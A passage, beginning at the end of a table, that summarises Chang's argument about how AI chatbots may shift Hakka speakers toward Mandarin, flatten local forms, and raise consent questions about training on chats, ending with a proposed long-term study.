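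| Outsiders decide what counts as correct | Speakers can correct the system and control the reuse of their words |

The first condition concerns convenience. People can value Hakka and still use Mandarin with a chatbot because the chatbot works better in Mandarin. Suppose that each month 10% of those who write to a chatbot in Hakka switch to Mandarin after a bad answer, and 2% of those who had switched return to Hakka. Eventually, 17% of these users would be using Hakka. If better answers halved the rate of switching to Mandarin, 29% would. Nobody leaves the service, so the switching could not be detected from the total number of users.

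Chang warns against counting all switching as a loss, since multilingual people often change languages by choice. Only the extra switching that bad answers cause among people who would rather have continued in Hakka should count. The study in Curaçao and Aruba could not separate the two kinds of switching, because the chatbot began in English and the researchers did not vary how well it wrote Papiamentu.

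A chatbot could make Hakka popular with learners while teaching them all the same version of it. Chang cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which AI rewriting kept the main content but reduced variation in the complexity of the writing. The study doesn't establish that this happens in Hakka, but it suggests that checking whether a chatbot preserves the meaning of a Hakka sentence would not be enough to tell whether it preserves local words or forms of politeness.

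The last row of the table complicates the case for training on chats. Chang points out that people don't agree to let a company collect or reuse their words just by using a chatbot more. If Hakka speakers withheld their conversations, the model might learn less from their current writing. If they shared their conversations but had no say over corrections, a developer could treat local forms as mistakes and train the next model to avoid them. Chang expects community control to help find and fix such errors, but speakers may disagree about which forms are right, and official experts may favour the dominant variety.

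To test these ideas, researchers could give some Hakka speakers a chatbot with better Hakka and others the current version, then follow both groups for several years. They would need to record separately which participants still used the chatbot, which language participants chose for each task, how varied their unaided writing was, and how much their opinions differed. Chang doubts AI can replace parents who speak Hakka to their children, so even a good result might not last.
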